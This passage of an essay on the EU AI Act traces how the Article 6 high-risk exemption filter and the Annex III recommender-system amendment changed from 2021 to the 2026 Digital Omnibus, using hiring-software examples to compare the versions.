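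The entry also fit poorly with the logic of Annex III, because Tudorache had argued that a system's purpose should determine its tier, and this entry depended partly on the size of the company using it. A social network with 40 million users could have run identical ranking software without any high-risk duties. There is a good reason to consider size, since a slight tilt towards one party's posts hardly matters on a small forum but could matter a great deal when tens of millions of people see it. Tudorache and Benifei had used similar reasoning in 2022, when they justified listing election tools by the number of citizens such tools could influence.

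A broader objection is that a list which keeps growing abandons the risk-based approach, because legislators end up labelling as high-risk whatever worries them most that year. CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association for technology companies, argued during the trilogues that applying high-risk requirements to low-risk systems "clearly would be disproportionate". It was writing about general-purpose AI, but the principle is the same. The journal article *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (2023) argued that Parliament had set its demands "intentionally high" as a tactic, expecting to give some of them up. The recommender provision would fit that pattern, though the article's examples are AI literacy and the general principles for all AI.

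The length of the high-risk list is weak evidence against it, since most AI remained outside Annex III in every version and Parliament removed uses as well as adding them. A law can add entries and stay risk-based if legislators identify a harm and have reason to think the high-risk duties would reduce it. Exam monitoring easily meets both conditions. For recommender systems, Parliament identified a serious harm but gave little reason to think these duties were the right remedy, given what the Digital Services Act already required.

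Parliament seems to have recognised that bargaining was a poor way to maintain the list. It asked the new AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk, and told the Commission to consider each year whether Annex III needed new headings. Versions of both ideas are in the final Act, though the Commission still can't add a heading by itself.

### Rejection and what followed

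Bertuzzi reports that the negotiators rejected the recommender amendment. It isn't publicly clear who opposed it or whether Parliament got anything in return. The Council had settled its position in late 2022, before the groups in Parliament agreed on the amendment, so it wasn't committed to defending it. The most likely reason for the rejection is overlap with the Digital Services Act.

The final Act supports that guess. Recital 118 notes that AI built into very large platforms and search engines already falls under the Digital Services Act's risk management rules. It presumes that the corresponding AI Act obligations are met, unless significant systemic risks emerge that those rules don't cover. Parliament had wanted compliance with the AI Act to help platforms satisfy the Digital Services Act, but the negotiators agreed on roughly the reverse.

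Bertuzzi raised the possibility in November 2024 that recommender systems could return "via a backdoor". One of Annex III's headings covers employment and "access to self-employment", and its vague wording leaves doubt about whether it includes platforms for user-generated content. A woman who earns her living from cooking videos depends on ranking software for her audience much as a courier depends on an app for deliveries. But a system is high-risk under this heading only if it is used for recruitment or for decisions within a working relationship, such as allocating tasks or evaluating performance. A regulator would have to accept that ranking a video is one of these uses, which is conceivable where a platform pays creators under contract but hard to argue for ordinary users.

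The Digital Omnibus of 2026 instead changed supervision. According to *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, an announcement of the political agreement, it strengthens the AI Office's enforcement powers over certain systems, including those embedded in very large platforms and search engines. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also supervises these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. This arrangement is close to the one Parliament wanted in recital 40b and provides some of the central enforcement Tudorache called for in 2022.

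Olaizola Rosenblat reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Under Parliament's 2023 wording, Reddit's feed would probably have become high-risk, but the entry would not have covered ChatGPT, which is neither a social network nor, legally, a platform. Under the current Act, the AI Office can ask whether Reddit's feed breaks the ban on harmful manipulation, but it can't demand the documentation required of a high-risk system unless the feed has another use listed in Annex III.

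## The significant-risk filter in Article 6, from 2023 to 2026

In the Commission's 2021 proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. Parliament's text of June 2023 added uses to the list but also required a significant risk of harm, so a provider could argue that its own product posed no such risk. The negotiators rewrote this filter before the Act became law, and the EU changed the rules around it again in 2026.

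A company might sell employers two tools, one that files job applications under the right vacancy and another that scores and ranks the applicants, so that a recruiter with 400 applications reads only the top 30. Annex III covers AI used for recruitment, so under the 2021 proposal both tools would probably have been high-risk. The company would have needed the same data checks, logs and documentation for the filing tool as for the one that largely decides who gets an interview.

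### Two filters

The Council was the first to propose an exemption for listed systems, in the negotiating position it adopted in December 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) presents that text alongside the Commission's and Parliament's. A listed system would not be high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The Council wanted the Commission to specify in binding rules what counted as accessory.

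Under the European Parliament's text, a listed system was instead high-risk if it posed a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, a significant risk to the environment also counted. Parliament defined a significant risk as one that is "significant as a result of the combination" of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and of its ability to affect an individual, many people or a particular group. This definition is circular, and although it lists what a provider should weigh, it sets no threshold. Parliament left the rest to Commission guidelines, which were due six months before the law entered into force. That deadline is odd because a regulation can't bind the Commission before then.

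The procedure was more precise than the definition. A provider that thought its system was exempt had to send a notice with its reasons to the national supervisory authority, or to the AI Office if it intended the system for use in two or more member states. The authority had three months to object. The provider could start selling the system in the meantime, but faced a fine for doing so if it had misclassified the system. Each authority had to report every year on the notices it had received and its decisions on them.

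An authority's silence did not count as approval, since it could still act later against a system that turned out to be dangerous. But the fine applied only to providers that went to market before the three months were up, so a company had reason to wait unless it was confident enough to start selling on the first day.

Both filters would probably have exempted the filing tool. A misfiled application can keep someone from getting a job, but the mistake is easy to notice and correct. The ranking tool shows the difference between the filters more clearly. Under the Council's version, the company could have argued that the recruiter makes the decision and the score is only an aid, although that argument is weak when the recruiter never opens the other 370 applications. Under Parliament's version, the company would have had to show that wrongly excluding people from interviews was not a significant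 harm, or was very unlikely.

Tudorache's own part in the test is unclear. In 2022 he was fighting for a forerunner, a filter to keep industrial AI out of the Act, but it would have exempted a whole field of use without weighing the risk of each system. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support*, published just before the committee vote of May 2023, reports that members of Parliament had agreed on the "significant" risk test. It quotes Tudorache on fines and on the timetable, but not on the test. He doesn't seem to have argued for the test publicly, though it suited his earlier argument for letting firms with harmless products "scale down".

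### The objection that firms would judge themselves

On 7 September 2023, during the trilogues, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published a statement with 118 organisations, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (Aszódi, 2023). The signatories blamed the filter on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players". They objected that a company subject to the law could "unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them", and asked legislators to restore the Commission's original wording.

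"Unilaterally" describes the Council's version better than Parliament's, which included a notice, a deadline and a fine. Under the original wording, a company also had to classify its own system, by deciding whether the intended purpose matched an entry in Annex III. The objection still has merit because that decision is easier to check than a judgment about risk. A regulator or a journalist can often tell from a brochure that a product ranks job applicants. To test a claim that the ranking poses no significant risk, they would need error rates and test data that only the provider has. An authority with three months and many notices to review might well have let doubtful claims through.

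Going back to the 2021 text would have solved this problem, but it would also have put the filing tool back under the full set of duties. The statement called for an "objective, coherent and legally certain process" but did not explain how that process should treat trivial tools.

Parliament's own legal service also criticised the exemptions that autumn. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* mentions its reservations without setting out the reasoning, and reports that the lead negotiators kept the filter anyway. Their revised text relied on four exemption conditions. A provider could claim an exemption for a system that:

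- had minimal influence on the outcome of a decision;
- augmented work done by people;
- identified patterns in decisions;
- did preparatory work for a listed use.

A system that profiled individuals stayed high-risk. Market surveillance authorities could examine a provider's classification and fine the provider if it was wrong, and the Commission could adjust the conditions in some circumstances.

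This partly answered the September statement. The provider still classified its own system first, but outsiders can check the conditions more easily than a claim about probability and severity, because the conditions describe what a tool does. The revision also brought Parliament closer to the Council, since most conditions concern the system's role in a decision.

### The final Article 6

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. In the final Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The Act no longer defines "significant risk". Under Article 6(3), a system qualifies if it meets one of four conditions, which in a recruitment office might look like this:

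- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications by vacancy;
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review, as when it points out that an interview panel has marked more harshly than in previous years;
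- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act uses the definition in EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including performance at work. A tool that scores and ranks job applicants clearly does this, so it stays high-risk. A tool that only files applications is exempt, and Recital 53 gives software that classifies incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if the filing tool also sorts applications into "strong" and "weak", it is evaluating people and loses the exemption.

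Article 6(4) replaced Parliament's notice procedure. The provider now documents its assessment before the system goes on the market, registers the system in the EU database, and shows the assessment to national authorities on request. Nobody has to review the assessment beforehand. If an authority later finds that the system is high-risk, it can order the provider to comply. Under Article 80, it can also fine the provider if the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules, which is harder to prove than an honest mistake.

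Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Brussels Sphinx's Riddle*, give the most detailed criticism of the result. They find phrases such as "narrow procedural task" too vague for a provider to know in advance whether its system qualifies. For example, software that only highlights sentencing trends for judges is hard to tell apart from software that steers them towards a particular sentence. They cite research, including a Microsoft Research survey of office workers, in which people who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about its output. The survey relied on self-reports, so it is modest evidence, but it suggests that a tool can have a large practical influence even when its formal role is preparatory.

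The profiling rule protects applicants from the most obvious version of this problem but does less for borderline products. Suppose the company launches a third tool, which condenses each application to three lines. Its makers would call that preparatory work, but a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could lead to rejection as surely as a low score. Whether writing that summary counts as "evaluating" the person is debatable.

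The profiling rule also has a drafting flaw. Bertolini and colleagues point out that the English and German versions apply it notwithstanding the exemption, while the Italian version applies it without prejudice to the exemption, which nearly reverses the meaning. Under the Italian wording, a provider of profiling software could still argue that its system poses no significant risk. The Commission's online compliance checker follows the English reading, and a court probably would too, because the Italian reading leaves the rule with very little effect.

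Their other main complaint is that no authority ever confirms the classification. An honest provider may learn only after finishing its product that it should have met the high-risk requirements, and may then have to redesign it. A less honest one has a reason to classify a doubtful system as harmless and let other people bear the consequences. Parliament's three-month procedure would have reduced both problems, but only if the authorities had enough staff to read the notices. The final version requires less work from regulators but leaves everyone else less certain about which systems are high-risk.

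| Version | Filing tool | Ranking tool | Check on a provider's claim to be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | High-risk | High-risk | No exemption to claim |
| Council, December 2022 | Exempt | Probably high-risk, but arguable | No special procedure |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Exempt | High-risk unless the provider shows there is no significant risk | Reasoned notice; three months for the authority to object |
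| Negotiators' text, autumn 2023 | Exempt | High-risk, because it profiles people | Authorities can examine the classification and impose fines |
| Final Act, 2024 | Exempt | High-risk, because it profiles people | Registration with a summary of reasons; full assessment on request |
| After the Omnibus, 2026 | Exempt | High-risk, because it profiles people | Registration without the summary; full assessment on request |

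### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to explain the classification rules, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026.

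The guidelines won't be binding even when they are final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. According to its summary of the draft, the Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under the draft, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of Annex III, so the company can't exempt its ranking tool by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice.

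Under the draft, a clause in the terms and conditions that forbids high-risk uses is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's marketing encourages those uses. If the company sold its filing tool with the promise that employers would "see the best people first", that promise could count against it. For employment tools, the main questions are whether the system could limit access to jobs or lead to discrimination. On that approach, the three-line summariser looks fairly close to high-risk. The draft is a reasonable answer to the complaint about vagueness, although a provider now has to read the Act together with a long document that may still change.

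The filter does not address risky systems missing from Annex III. Bertolini and colleagues mention mental health chatbots, which can affect people profoundly but may fall outside the high-risk category. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission named therapy chatbots among the issues to monitor in its review of 22 May 2026, but thought it premature to amend the lists.

### The Omnibus: registration and safety components

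The Commission wanted to use the Digital Omnibus to abolish the registration of exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council refused. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The law did shorten the registration form, removing the list of member states where the system is available and the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk.

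The second deletion is short but important. Under Parliament's 2023 text, an authority would have received the provider's reasons before or at the start of sales. Under the 2024 Act, anyone could have read a summary of them in the database. Now the entry only has to name the condition the provider relies on, and the reasoning stays in the company's files until an authority asks for it. A rejected applicant or a campaign group could still find the filing tool in the database, but would learn little about whether the exemption was justified. The summary can't have been much of a burden, since it was only a few sentences and the company must write the full assessment anyway.

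The Omnibus also narrowed the other route to high-risk status, through product-safety law. AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Bertolini and colleagues had called the Act's definition of that term circular. They asked whether a mobile robot's safety components include only its brakes or also the vision system that triggers them, since a fault in almost any part could contribute to an accident. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component.

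That helps with easy cases, such as software that makes a machine use less power. But under the Omnibus, a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The robot's vision system would probably qualify for that reason, though it remains unsettled how remote a system's contribution to an accident can be for the system to count.

The Omnibus also revives an idea from 2023, when Parliament wanted the product route to count only outside checks "related to risks for health and safety". The final Act left those words out. Under the Omnibus, a product that needs an outside check solely because of radio interference, for example, no longer meets the condition.

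### The delay and the systems already on sale

No provider has had to use the filter yet, because the Omnibus postponed Article 6 and other provisions to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote of 16 June 2026 as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Lawmakers said they postponed the provisions because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

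In May 2023, Tudorache told Agence Europe that the Act would need one to two years to become fully effective, so that governments could hire staff and prepare. It entered into force in August 2024, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect. He was right that preparation would be an obstacle, but he underestimated it. Public comments from him since the December 2023 deal on the delay or the filter's final form are hard to find.

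The delay also widens an existing gap in the Act. High-risk rules don't apply to systems that were on the market before the starting date, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus postponed that date by 16 months for Annex III systems and clarified that the exemption covers a whole model. If the company sells one copy of its ranking tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

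Soares (2026) collected criticism of this before the final agreement in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, also used hiring software as her example, saying it "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, warned that companies would have an incentive to rush their riskiest products to market because those products carry the most duties.

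There is a case for exempting older products, because a company that built its software lawfully would otherwise have to rebuild or withdraw it. But hiring software rarely stays the same for long, so much depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's recitals equate the term with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. That definition is hard to apply to a tool sold before the deadline, which never had such an assessment. If retraining the ranking tool on new applications counts as a significant change, most such products will come under the rules fairly soon. Otherwise, they may stay exempt "indefinitely", as Caroli put it. The company that sells the tool will be the first to decide whether retraining counts.
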